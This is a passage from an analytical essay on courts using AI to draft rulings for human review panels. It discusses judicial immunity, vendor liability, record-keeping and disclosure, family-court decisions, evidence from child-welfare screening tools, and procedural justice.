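| The judge who signed | The summary and draft, and the reply if they had opened it | Whether to read the file, change the result or refuse to sign | Reversal on appeal, or discipline for misconduct |
| The other panel members | The same | Their own votes | Removal from the panel, or discipline if they are judges |
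| Court administration | Test results and reports of failures, if it collected any | The choice of tool, the time per case and what reviewers see | Audits, budget cuts or dismissal of managers |
| The vendor | Its own tests and customers' complaints | The instructions to the model, the document search and the screen layout | Loss of the contract, or damages owed to the court |
| The model developer | General test results, but nothing about her case | Training, updates and the withdrawal of old versions | Loss of customers |

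Official guidance usually holds the judge primarily responsible. The Illinois guidelines in IARDC's *Thinking About Using Generative AI?* say that the code of judicial conduct applies fully to AI and that judges remain ultimately responsible for their rulings. But disciplinary bodies generally leave honest legal mistakes to the appeal courts. A judge who signs a ruling without reading the reply comes closer to misconduct, but the borrower would have to prove it.

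Courts treat lawyers more harshly than they treat judges. CalMatters reports that a Los Angeles lawyer was fined $10,000 for citing cases that don't exist. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge in Louisiana, points out in ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* that when judges make such mistakes, "it becomes the law". The borrower has to pay until another court intervenes.

Court managers may have influenced the result more than the judge did. If they allowed four minutes per file, they made it likely that nobody would open the reply. They may also know too little about the tool's effects. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice “not being measured”* reports a warning from Dr Sargeant, a researcher, that nobody is measuring how AI in UK justice affects fairness or people's understanding of their cases.

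Managers have less protection from lawsuits than judges do. In *Forrester v. White* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a judge who dismissed a probation officer had acted as an administrator, so he did not have a judge's absolute immunity. Buying software looks more like hiring staff than deciding a case. But other immunities may protect the court as part of the state, and the borrower would have to show that the purchase caused her loss.

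The vendor owes its duties mainly to the court, because the borrower has no contract with the vendor. American law also tends to restrict negligence claims between strangers when the loss is purely financial. Klapper, who sells Learned Hand, argues that his tool has an advantage over humans because courts can test it for bias, though he doesn't claim it is free of bias. That puts much of the burden on courts to test the tool themselves or insist on seeing the company's tests.

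The developer of the underlying model is even harder to hold responsible. Learned Hand combines models from three developers, so the borrower would first have to find out whose model produced the summary.

### *Phillips v. Parlade*

A federal court in Nevada has considered whether a judge who relies entirely on AI loses immunity. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, sued Mari Parlade, the state judge in his family case. She had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because, according to Yona in *No Can Sue*, they lacked a heading that local rules require, "Memorandum of Points and Authorities". Phillips said he had included the heading, but not in capital letters. He inferred that AI had read the motions and failed to recognise the heading, and that Parlade had not checked.

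His argument ran as follows:

1. A judge is immune only for judicial acts, and only if the court did not clearly lack jurisdiction.
2. A ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act, and no court has jurisdiction to issue one.
3. Parlade relied "wholly on artificial intelligence".
4. She is therefore not immune.

Judge Gloria Navarro rejected the second premise and dismissed the case on 12 August 2026. Courts decide whether an act is judicial by asking whether it is a normal judicial function, whether it took place in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealings with the judge acting in an official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, and Phillips's case was before Parlade. None of the four factors concerns how much thought the judge gave to the ruling.

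The Supreme Court had already taken immunity much further in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). It held that an Indiana judge was immune after he approved a mother's request to sterilise her 15-year-old daughter, without a hearing or notice to the girl. The usual justification is that judges who feared lawsuits from losing parties would decide less independently, and that those parties can appeal instead.

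Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI. Berman (2026) notes in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI* that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade did. Navarro also did not need to decide whether total reliance on AI would violate due process. She left open whether the *Rooker-Feldman* doctrine barred the suit. That doctrine stops lower federal courts from hearing what amount to appeals against state judgments.

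Phillips was also a poor candidate to bring the first such case. According to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), it was at least his tenth federal suit over alleged misconduct connected with state courts, none of them successful. In the order, a magistrate judge told him to explain why the court should not restrict his future filings.

His claim would probably have failed even with better evidence. Volokh explains in Reason that under this decision Parlade could not be sued in federal court even if she had relied entirely on AI. Another federal district court could disagree, since the decision doesn't bind it. According to Volokh, a litigant can still appeal to a higher state court, ask it for a writ ordering the judge to correct the error, or raise the matter in disciplinary proceedings.

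An appeal could get the borrower's money back from the card company, while discipline would only affect the judge. Both depend on evidence of what the judge did. A missed heading is poor evidence of AI use, because a hurried clerk could miss it too.

Navarro's reasoning would probably protect panel members who issue rulings, but not everyone who checks those rulings. In *Antoine v. Byers & Anderson* (1993), the Supreme Court refused absolute immunity to a court reporter who had failed to produce a transcript, because her work did not involve the kind of discretion judges exercise. A technician who only checks citations might not have absolute immunity either. The reviewers with the most power over the result could therefore have the strongest protection from lawsuits.

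### When a private company owns the tool

Courts have less power to demand explanations from a tool's makers if they don't own the tool. Natalie Byrom, a former technology adviser to the courts service in England and Wales, examines this problem in *Delegated by default?* (2026), a report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory. According to a summary of her argument in *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026), the courts used to favour technology that the public sector built and owned, but tight budgets, disappointing results from a £1 billion digital reform programme and the rapid growth of generative AI pushed them towards private suppliers. Byrom calls this "delegation by default" because nobody designed it as a policy, and she finds the existing protections wholly inadequate.

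Some of Byrom's evidence concerns services that people use before they reach court. An industry tracker listed eight companies offering family law services. She found that only three plausibly offered dispute resolution and none came under legal services regulation. The competition authority had opened an investigation into one over concerns that it misled consumers. She argues that a parent who follows bad advice from a general chatbot has no redress. None of these services produces rulings, so they are only indirect evidence about the tools judges use.

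In April 2025, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) announced that a private version of Microsoft Copilot, called Copilot Chat, was available on judges' devices. Family judges have used a secure version, and Byrom complains that the permitted uses have emerged piecemeal through guidance, policy documents and speeches. Microsoft itself has warned against using Copilot "in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights", and custody orders affect people's legal rights.

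The warning doesn't make a ruling unlawful, and a judge who uses Copilot only to tidy a list of dates could argue that the warning doesn't apply. But if a faulty summary led to a wrong order, Microsoft could cite its warning and the courts service could cite the judge's duty to check, which would leave only the judge to answer for the error.

According to the New Law Journal, Birss has said that judges in England have a second secure system as well as Copilot, based on in-house development by the courts service and the Ministry of Justice. Public control makes it easier to keep records and investigate failures, although a system built in-house may still run on a private company's model.

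### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the title term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In her account, blaming that person protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank. That tank stayed full, and their inference was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with the pipe whose blockage started the accident. Elish accepts that the operators made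 mistakes, but argues that the focus on them hid the role of designers, managers and regulators.

A panel that has four minutes and sees only the AI's summary is in much the same position, because the summary can mislead it like a faulty gauge. This doesn't apply to a judge who has the whole file, enough time and the power to refuse. English policy holds the judge fully accountable for every AI output. That is fair if the judge has time to check them all, but otherwise it would create a moral crumple zone, where the judge takes the blame for errors they had little chance to catch.

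Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the passengers, blaming the judge does not help the borrower, who is still losing $125 a week.

Adding two reviewers can make it harder to say who was at fault. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to identify anyone morally responsible for it.

Sharing the work can also weaken the check, because each panel member may expect the others to do it. Suppose a judge working alone opens the borrower's original reply in 90 percent of cases, while each member of a three-person panel opens it in only 40 percent. If the members act independently, nobody on the panel opens the reply in about 22 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent for the single judge. To do better than this hypothetical judge, each member would have to open the reply in more than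 about 54 percent of cases.

But responsibility doesn't have to shrink when more people share it. When several people jointly cause a loss, the law often makes each of them liable for all of it. Judges on appeal courts usually sign their opinions and publish their dissents, so the public knows how each of them voted. A court could similarly name one panel member to read the whole file and certify having done so, and record each other member's vote and reasons. The named member would then answer for the unread reply, and all three for the result. Managers would still answer for the workload, and the vendor for the summary. If the court published only "approved by the panel", the borrower would have no specific person to question.

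### When nobody tells the parties

The borrower can't ask any of these people about the software if she doesn't know the court used it. CalMatters found that most California superior courts now have policies on generative AI. Roughly a dozen of the 51 courts that had answered its requests said they used AI tools from LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters or Microsoft. Under the Los Angeles and Riverside policies, the borrower would receive no notice if the judge had changed even one sentence of the AI's draft. Even some Los Angeles judges found out about the Learned Hand contract only at a presentation in March, after the pilot had begun.

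Los Angeles says it tests the tool only on motions that judges have already decided, so perhaps no borrower has yet lost a case this way. If one did, she would generally have 30 days after receiving formal notice of the judgment to appeal over a debt of this size. Without knowing about the AI, she could still win by pointing out that the ruling wrongly treats the account as undisputed. But she would be much less able to show why the mistake happened or whether the same software had left out other borrowers' denials, and she could not argue that the judge had anchored on the draft. One Los Angeles judge, speaking about criminal petitions, told CalMatters of a fear that courts using such drafts would "get stuck to that initial analysis".

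England may soon require witnesses of fact to declare that AI did not generate or influence the substance of their statements. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, has recommended this declaration, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). The proposal does not cover judges.

*Cornwall Council v M and F* (2026), a case about care orders for three children, shows how AI use can go unnoticed without such a rule. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence Due To Concerns About AI* (2026) describes a social worker's reports to the Family Court, two of which still contained Copilot's comments on its own drafting. One comment described a version as more likely to withstand cross-examination. The parties might never have known to ask about AI if she had deleted the comments. She said in evidence that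 AI had generated one entire report from her notes, and the court gave her evidence little weight, partly for that reason.

### The records an appeal would need

A court could keep five records for each AI-driven decision:

- the AI's draft, with the summary and documents behind it, to show whether the software received her denial and left it out
- every change between the draft and the final ruling
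- each reviewer's reasons, with the time when the reviewer wrote them and first saw the draft
- the override rate, meaning how often reviewers reject the AI's proposed result
- the version of the model and the instructions it received

The records are most useful together. If nobody changed the draft, the panel may have ignored the borrower's reply or may have agreed with the draft after careful study, and only the recorded reasons and times can help show which happened. A low override rate is informative only if the court also knows how many planted errors those reviewers caught.

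The court should save the AI's draft because it may not be able to produce the same one again. Developers withdraw old models, and a model can give different answers to the same question. The vendor may hold some of these records, so the court also needs a contract that gives it access to them. In the EU, the AI Act will require automatic logging for high-risk court tools.

In *Abbott v MOD* (2026), the English High Court gave no weight to expert evidence based on an AI tool's output, because nobody could establish how the tool had reached its results. It would be odd for a court to rely on its own AI tool if the parties were no better able to examine it.

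Many judges would object to releasing drafts. Courts normally keep a law clerk's draft confidential so that judges feel free to change their minds, and the Supreme Court's 1941 *Morgan* ruling protects judges from questions about how they decided. That is a good reason to keep an AI draft private if the judge asked for it after deciding. But a draft that proposes a result before the judge has decided is more like an American magistrate's recommendation, which the parties receive and can oppose before the judge rules. The borrower therefore has a strong claim to see such a draft.

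### Would disclosure lead to endless challenges?

Courts also have reason to fear that every losing party would appeal because AI was involved. Litigants can use AI to produce motions in minutes, and Phillips filed a federal suit based on a heading. Losing parties would probably quote a low override rate in every appeal, even though it isn't evidence about their own cases.

How serious this would be depends on what courts disclose. Most of the federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey had used some AI tool. If every use required a notice, parties would see so many notices that they would learn little from them. The Family Court in *Cornwall* distinguished low-risk uses, such as transcription and spelling, from uses that need more caution. A court could similarly require notice only when AI summarised the evidence or proposed the result.

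Appeal courts also commonly disregard errors that could not have changed the outcome. They could apply the same rule here. A borrower would then have to identify a missing fact or false statement that could have changed the outcome, and could not win merely by showing that AI was used.

The time a court spends screening challenges would depend heavily on how many people complained. Suppose disclosure leads to 60 extra challenges for every 1,000 rulings, and a court lawyer needs 15 minutes to screen each one. Screening them all takes 15 hours, and if the lawyer finds three serious mistakes, that is five hours for each mistake found. If 600 people complain and the lawyer finds the same three mistakes, screening takes 150 hours, or 50 for each mistake. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a court should try disclosure in one type of case and count the challenges before extending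 it.

The court could also release the records in stages. Everyone would receive a short notice with the ruling, anyone could ask for the AI's draft before the deadline to appeal, and the court would open the detailed logs only to a party who had identified a specific error. The borrower would learn from the notice that AI had proposed the result, and she would see that the draft left out her denial. Records might also prevent some appeals. A log could have shown within minutes whether any AI had read Phillips's motions.

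The same records could help people who never appeal. Once the court knew that one version of the software had dropped the borrower's denial, it could search for other rulings made with that version, compare the summaries with the original replies, and write to the people whose denials were also missing.

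## Whether oversight works in family cases

The fifth premise in the argument for panels is that oversight works in family cases as well as civil ones. This is much more plausible for some kinds of family court decisions than for others.

### Support, property and where the child lives

Child support is the family decision most like a debt claim. Every US state has a formula for it, and judges must use the result unless it would be unfair in that case. In most states, the formula starts from both parents' incomes. Suppose a father earns $4,000 a month and a mother, with whom the child lives, earns $2,000. If the state's table puts the cost of raising the child at $1,200, the father pays two-thirds of it, or $800. If an AI draft says $600, a reviewer with the pay slips and the table can find the mistake in minutes. Review is harder if the father works for himself and the mother says he is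 hiding income.

Dividing property is partly a calculation too. A reviewer can check who owns the house, what is in the bank accounts and how an expert valued a pension. California courts generally split equally whatever a couple acquired during the marriage. In most other states, the judge decides what division is fair, and two judges could reasonably give different shares to a wife who stopped working for ten years to raise children.

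| Decision | What a reviewer can look up | What takes judgment | How well a later correction works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child support | Incomes, nights with each parent, the calculation | Whether a parent is hiding income, whether the formula is unfair here | Usually well, through later payments |
| Property | Ownership, balances, valuations | What share is fair | Fairly well for money, less so for a home already sold |
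| Where the child lives | Dates, quotations, school and police records | Which home is better for the child | Often badly, because the child has settled |

A panel could therefore review AI-drafted support orders much as it would review debt rulings.

### The best interests of the child

Courts decide where a child lives based on the child's best interests, regardless of what the parents want or deserve. In England, the Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the court's "paramount consideration". Judges must consider the child's wishes, needs and background, each parent's ability to meet those needs, any harm the child has suffered or may suffer, and the likely effect of a change. The Act doesn't set the weight of each factor, so a judge may have to decide whether living with a sister matters more than living near a better school.

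In 1975, the American law professor Robert Mnookin wrote that to apply this standard rationally, a judge would have to know the possible outcomes of each arrangement, how likely each outcome was, and how much value to place on it. He argued that judges usually can't make the predictions and that society doesn't agree on the values. One judge might give priority to a calm home and another to a close bond with a brother, without either making a mistake.

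Even professionals who know a family well can change their minds. In *N and S, Re*, an English case about whether to remove children from their parents, the recommendations of the three social workers most closely involved developed as the case went on. By the final hearing, the council's social worker and the children's guardian, who represents the children's interests in court, agreed on an immediate move to a residential children's home, though they recognised that even this wasn't ideal.

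Live testimony also matters more in family cases than in most debt claims. If a mother says the father threatened her and he denies it, the judge hears both answer questions. People are generally poor at detecting lies from a witness's manner, but questioning brings out details and contradictions that nobody wrote down. A panel that reads only the file misses these, and in courts that keep no word-for-word record it can't recover them.

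### Checking without an answer key

Worledge and colleagues could count reviewers' mistakes in Los Angeles because a debt file either proves the date of the last payment or doesn't. Some questions in a custody case also have a true answer, such as whether a father hit his son. English judges sometimes settle such facts at a separate hearing before they decide where the child should live. A court could test a panel on these questions by planting errors, for example by changing the date of a police report or leaving a child's letter out of the AI's summary.

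It can't plant a wrong answer about which home is better, because nobody knows the right answer. Even years later, nobody can observe how a girl who lived with her mother would have done with her father.

Appeal courts oversee family decisions partly by examining how the judge reasoned. Local Government Lawyer's *Council wins appeal over refusal of application* describes a case in which a judge refused to let a council end the placement of a mother and her eight-month-old baby in a residential unit. The Court of Appeal ruled for the council because the judge had done "no or no meaningful 'balance'" of the relevant factors.

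A panel could check an AI draft in the same way, by asking whether it weighs every relevant factor. But a language model can easily write a sensible paragraph about each factor, so this check would be worse at catching bad drafts than it is at catching careless judges.

Adding votes helps little, because Condorcet's theorem applies only where one answer is correct. If two of three members prefer the mother's home, their vote settles the case, but it is at most weak evidence that the third member is wrong. A court could still use Volokh's check for prejudice to test a model's consistency, by swapping the parents' sexes and seeing whether the recommendation changed. Passing would show that the model was free of one bias in that case, but it could still be making bad predictions about children.

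### The cost of delay

Extra checking takes time, and in a custody case much of the harm from delay falls on the child. A company that waits six months for its money can receive interest, but six months is a tenth of a five-year-old's life. The Children Act requires judges to assume that delay is likely to harm the child.

Delay can also leave a wrong ruling in place. Suppose an AI-driven decision places a girl with her father in January, and an appeal panel takes up the case in September. By then she has changed schools, made friends and settled in. The panel members might all agree that she should have gone to her mother, but still decide that a second move would do her more harm than staying.

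English courts have had to weigh re-examining the facts against the children's need for a settled result. Wilson Solicitors' *Judicial warnings against unverified AI use* describes a father who applied in January 2025 to reopen a court's 2021 findings that he had committed domestic abuse. He relied partly on AI-generated case law. The court held that reopening the findings would probably not change the decision about contact and would be against the children's best interests.

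An approval panel is therefore usually better for children than an appeal panel, as long as it decides within days rather than months. But the approval panel has less information, because the losing parent hasn't yet explained what is wrong with the ruling.

### When staff saw the wrong scores

Most of the evidence on human oversight of algorithms in family matters comes from child protection, where staff decide which families to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect or abuse, the software combines hundreds of pieces of data about the family, such as earlier welfare reports and criminal records.

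The first version estimated how likely each child was to enter foster care and how likely someone was to report the family again. It turned the higher estimate into a score from 1 to 20. If the foster care score was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Foster care placements and repeat reports are only rough measures of abuse, since the agency's own decisions help determine which children enter foster care.

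A technical fault then created an unplanned test of the staff by making the software miscount its data and show the wrong score for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with those the software should have shown, in 11,802 reports where staff could choose whether to investigate.

Staff investigated 66 percent of the cases that the tool marked for mandatory investigation. They investigated 57 percent of the cases it marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. Investigators later opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, but for only 15 percent of the others, which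 suggests the staff had noticed real differences between the families.

The results suggest that people don't follow a machine blindly, but they are less encouraging about false alarms. Staff still investigated most of the families flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, because a "wrong" score here is one the software miscalculated, which isn't necessarily wrong about the child.

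De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff could open the family's records themselves and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A panel that saw only an AI's summary could not check the records, and a generation of judges who had always worked with AI would not have learned to decide without it, which is the loss of skill that Sales fears. Staff also received only a number. A written explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded them not to open the records.

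### Racial disparities in the same county

In 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues published *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, a study of the same tool. The county then sent them corrected data, and they reran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

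| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (estimate) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

The size of the last gap depends partly on the cutoff the researchers chose, under which 58 percent of all children would have been investigated if the tool had decided alone. Under a stricter rule, the tool marked 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of white children for mandatory investigation, and that gap of 11.7 points is still larger than the staff's. Human review therefore prevented most of the extra disparity that the software would have caused, but it left the disparity about where it had been before the county bought any software.

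In the first analysis, the tool alone made accurate decisions for 51.0 percent of children, and staff did so for 46.5 percent. In the second analysis, which used new data, the order reversed, with 48.4 percent for the tool and 50.4 percent for staff. The researchers then withdrew any claim about which was more accurate.

Stapleton and colleagues also question the accuracy measure. It counts a decision as accurate if it fits the outcomes the tool was built to predict, but staff were considering other things as well. They compare this to judging players at a game they are "not actually playing". Anyone who scored reviewers of custody rulings against a predicted outcome would face the same problem.

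Both studies are now dated because they cover the years up to 2018, and the county introduced a second version of the tool in December of that year, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still presents the tool as part of the county's current work. It describes the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years, and says that staff make the decision. By 2024, Los Angeles County and several counties in Colorado were using similar tools, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024).

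Families in Allegheny County and their lawyers aren't allowed to know the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The people with the strongest reason to look for a mistake therefore can't help the staff find it.

### A trial with teams of five

The closest thing to a test of an oversight panel is a randomised trial in child protection. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a US county where teams of about five workers, including at least one supervisor, meet each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. They have only minutes for each family. In a random subset of the trial's 4,681 cases, teams could also consult a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care. They consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

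Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children whose teams had access to the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. They didn't simply investigate the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could discuss what had changed since the last report. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

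Grimon and Mills could not test the software deciding alone, because that would have been neither legal nor practical. They instead estimated how the score would have done by itself, and concluded that teams with the score probably did better. They also found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams. The county did not assign workers to teams at random, though, so something other than team size could explain that result.

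This trial is strong evidence that a group of trained people can use a prediction about children without following it automatically, but it applies only partly to custody rulings. The teams decided whether to send an investigator, who would then meet the family and correct a bad guess. The researchers could also measure success in hospital records, which don't capture the harm in most custody disputes. And since teams made the decisions both with and without the score, the trial doesn't show that five people decide better than one.

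### Lighthouse in Australia

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's Lighthouse scheme shows what careful human review of screening results can involve, though the court doesn't call its questionnaire AI in any of its descriptions. When somebody applies for orders about a child, the court invites everyone in the case to answer yes-or-no questions about violence, abuse, drugs, alcohol and mental health. The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes, according to the court's *Lighthouse overview*.

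If the answers indicate high risk, a triage counsellor with training in family violence reviews the case and may phone the person. A judicial registrar, a court lawyer with some of a judge's powers, then considers whether to put the case on the Evatt List, where the judges are specially trained and the court gathers evidence early. Cases that are only about property or child support can't go on the list.

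The judge who decides the case cannot see the answers, and nobody can use them as evidence. Parents can therefore answer frankly, and a wrong risk rating can't directly influence the ruling. But a judge who receives a case from the Evatt List still knows that someone thought it dangerous.

The Federal Circuit and Family Court of Australia's *Lighthouse update* (2024) reports that more than 17,000 people completed the questionnaire in its first two years across 15 registries, and that it initially rated 61 percent of them as high risk. Counsellors carried out over 12,000 file reviews, and over 3,000 cases went on the list. Using the questionnaire therefore took a great deal of human work. Unlike a panel that rereads a file, counsellors can also learn something new by speaking to the person.

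People whose questionnaire answers put them at medium or lower risk receive safety planning and referrals online. A frightened parent who ticks "no" may therefore never speak to a counsellor, much as a default judgment that the AI doesn't flag may never reach a reviewer. In about a fifth of eligible cases, nobody completes the questionnaire.

*Re-examination of the Family Law Detection of Overall Risk Screen*, a study of 5,429 separated parents, found an earlier version of the screening questions suitable for indicating domestic violence and problems with wellbeing. It is harder to tell whether the whole scheme makes children safer. In 2024 the court announced a research project on the scheme's effectiveness, costs and benefits. Jennifer McIntosh, who wrote the original questionnaire, leads the research team, so an independent evaluation would also be useful.

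### Mistakes that arrive with the evidence

A panel that reviews rulings may step in too late, because AI can affect a case before the judge rules. According to a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), family court documents "frequently contain AI-generated content", partly because social workers use transcription tools.

In the care case *Cornwall Council v M and F*, an independent social worker wrote five assessments of who might care for three children after a court found that their parents had physically abused two of them and an older sibling. She left Copilot's comments in her reports, but nobody suggested that AI had written the ruling. *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (The Transparency Project, 2026) notes that courts usually give such an expert's conclusions considerable weight compared with those of other social workers in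 the case. An AI error in her report could therefore influence the outcome more than one in a judge's summary.

She had told the court that Copilot helped her organise information and draft, but did no analysis. AI generated the report from her notes, and the judge found that it had done the analysis too, although she maintained that the conclusions were her own. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, he found this partly because the report's tone and language differed markedly from hers when she gave evidence. A panel with only the documents could have spotted the stray comments, but it couldn't have compared the report with the way she gave evidence.

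The case doesn't show that AI led her to a wrong conclusion. The judge also found that her evidence lacked rigour, and it wasn't clear whether some other faults came from Copilot or her notes.

Transcription tools can introduce an error even earlier, when a social worker first talks to a parent. In Legal Futures' *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE explains that some tools use a language model to fill gaps when the sound is poor or there is a long silence, so the transcript reads smoothly but may contain things nobody said. She adds that some tools delete the recording within 30 days as standard, but the social worker may not give evidence until months later.

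AI summaries can put false statements into social work records, though nobody knows how often this happens. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, interviewed 39 social workers from 17 local authorities. Its research identified an AI summary that wrongly stated a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. If a council relied on such a note to take a child into care and the mother denied saying it, the court would have no recording to play. Lefley also warns that a parent who did make such a statement could falsely blame the software.

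Keeping the recording would protect the mother better than adding reviewers, because they would all read the same false note. In criminal cases, police and prosecutors in England already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it. JUSTICE wants judges, social workers, families and regulators to agree on standards for family cases that account for privacy and storage.

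A ban would also have drawbacks. Social workers told researchers that the tools let them leave work on time and spend longer preparing court documents, according to BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*.

### The divorce order with two invented cases

The Georgia Court of Appeals' decision in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025) shows how a court can adopt a faulty draft even when both sides have lawyers. Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publishing a notice. The court granted the divorce that July. She later asked it to reopen the case, saying that she had moved to Texas and that he hadn't tried hard enough to find her.

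The trial court held a hearing and refused, in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. Her husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, had already cited both cases in a written response, and she appears to have drafted the order too. Judges in many American state courts commonly rely on lawyers to prepare orders (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). The judge was therefore in much the same position as a panel approving an AI draft, except that the draft came from one of the parties.

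Shahid pointed out the invented cases on appeal. Lynch replied without addressing the point and cited 15 authorities, 11 of them invented or irrelevant. The appeal judges cancelled the order, fined Lynch $2,500 and told the trial court to hold a new hearing. They suspected the use of AI but made no finding about how the cases got into the order.

The appeal worked, but it was slow and dealt with only part of the problem. The trial judge signed the order in May 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025), and the appeal court ruled 13 months later, on 30 June 2025. The court could not decide whether the husband had looked for his wife properly, because the faulty order left it nothing it could meaningfully review, but she won the right to argue that point again.

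A trial court that missed two invented cases may not notice a less obvious error, such as an omitted sentence about a child's fear of one parent. A single incident can't show how often courts miss such errors.

### Adding a psychologist or social worker

A psychologist might notice something that three lawyers would miss, such as a child repeating an adult's phrases. Someone with different training may also make different mistakes, so the panel's members would share fewer errors.

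But professionals from one field can share mistakes too. According to Solicitors Journal's *F v M*, a judge in an English case criticised several professionals for presuming that abuse had happened before the court had made any findings. One support worker told the court, "we must always believe the children". Adding two people who held that view to a panel would have made an unfounded allegation harder to reject.

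Drawing a team from several agencies doesn't guarantee good predictions either. In *Unpacking Multiagency Structured Professional Judgment Risk Assessments for Family Violence*, Jolliffe Simpson, Joshi and Polaschek (2023) studied such teams in New Zealand, which rate families as low, medium or high risk. The ratings predicted further violence better than chance, but were poor predictors when the aggressor was a woman or Māori.

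A court would also have to check the expert's qualifications. In February 2026, the head of England's family courts issued guidance on choosing experts after a case involving an unregistered psychologist who claimed expertise in "parental alienation", the idea that one parent has turned a child against the other. The Transparency Project's *Family Court Reporting Watch Roundup February 2026* (2026) describes the judgment.

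Whether the psychologist is a witness or a panel member matters as much as who the psychologist is. Parents can question an expert who gives evidence, as the lawyers in the Cornwall case did, but not a panel member, whose opinion might decide the case in a private discussion. If a court appointed a psychologist to the panel, it could ask for a written opinion before the panel votes and let both parents answer it.

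A Norwegian case suggests that having an expert on the court does not make up for a lack of fresh evidence. A court made up of a judge, a psychologist and a lay member let foster parents adopt a boy against his mother's wishes. In *Strand Lobben v. Norway* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to family life, partly because nobody had carried out a new expert examination of the family before the decision.

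A social worker would probably help most by meeting the child and both parents, because that gives the panel information the AI never had. Such assessments add delay and expense, and courts don't always allow them. In April 2026, a father asked for an independent social worker's assessment midway through a final hearing in Oxford, but the judge refused and made final care orders for three children, according to Solicitors Journal's *Oxfordshire County Council v M & Ors*. A court that wanted both an AI draft and an assessment could send the social worker to the family at the start, which would limit the delay and let the social worker finish the report before the AI's answer could influence it.

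## Whether parties and the public trust reviewed AI rulings

The last premise in the argument for panels is that the parties and the public will accept AI-driven decisions that humans have reviewed. Acceptance matters because courts depend on most people obeying rulings without force. A card company with a judgment can take money from a borrower's wages even if she thinks the ruling was unfair, but a custody order may fail if a parent refuses to hand over the child, because no court can supervise every handover. Several experiments support the premise, but they mostly asked bystanders about imagined cases, and none tested a panel.

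### What makes a court seem fair

Tom Tyler, an American psychologist, surveyed 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 about the law and their dealings with the police and courts. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reported that people cared whether they won, but that their views of the authorities depended heavily on whether the procedure seemed fair. His work on this subject, known as procedural justice, identifies four things that people look for:

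- Voice: a chance to tell their side before the decision.
- Neutrality: a decision based on facts and rules that apply to everyone.
- Respect: polite treatment and attention to their rights.
- Trustworthy motives: signs that the decision-maker sincerely wants to do the right thing.

A borrower who loses might accept the result more readily if the ruling quotes her statement that she never opened the account and explains why the court didn't believe it. A panel she never meets can do this in writing, but it has fewer ways to show respect or good motives than a judge who speaks to her.

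People value having a say partly because it may change the result, but also for its own sake. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, students worked towards goals set by an experimenter. Students who could comment only after the experimenter had fixed the goals still thought the procedure fairer than students who couldn't comment at all, though less fair than those who commented beforehand. People can therefore feel heard even when what they say has no effect. That would not satisfy Fuller, who thought a judge must actually consider each side's arguments. But other research found that speaking up can make a procedure seem less fair to people who think their words have little influence.

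### John Smith's camera

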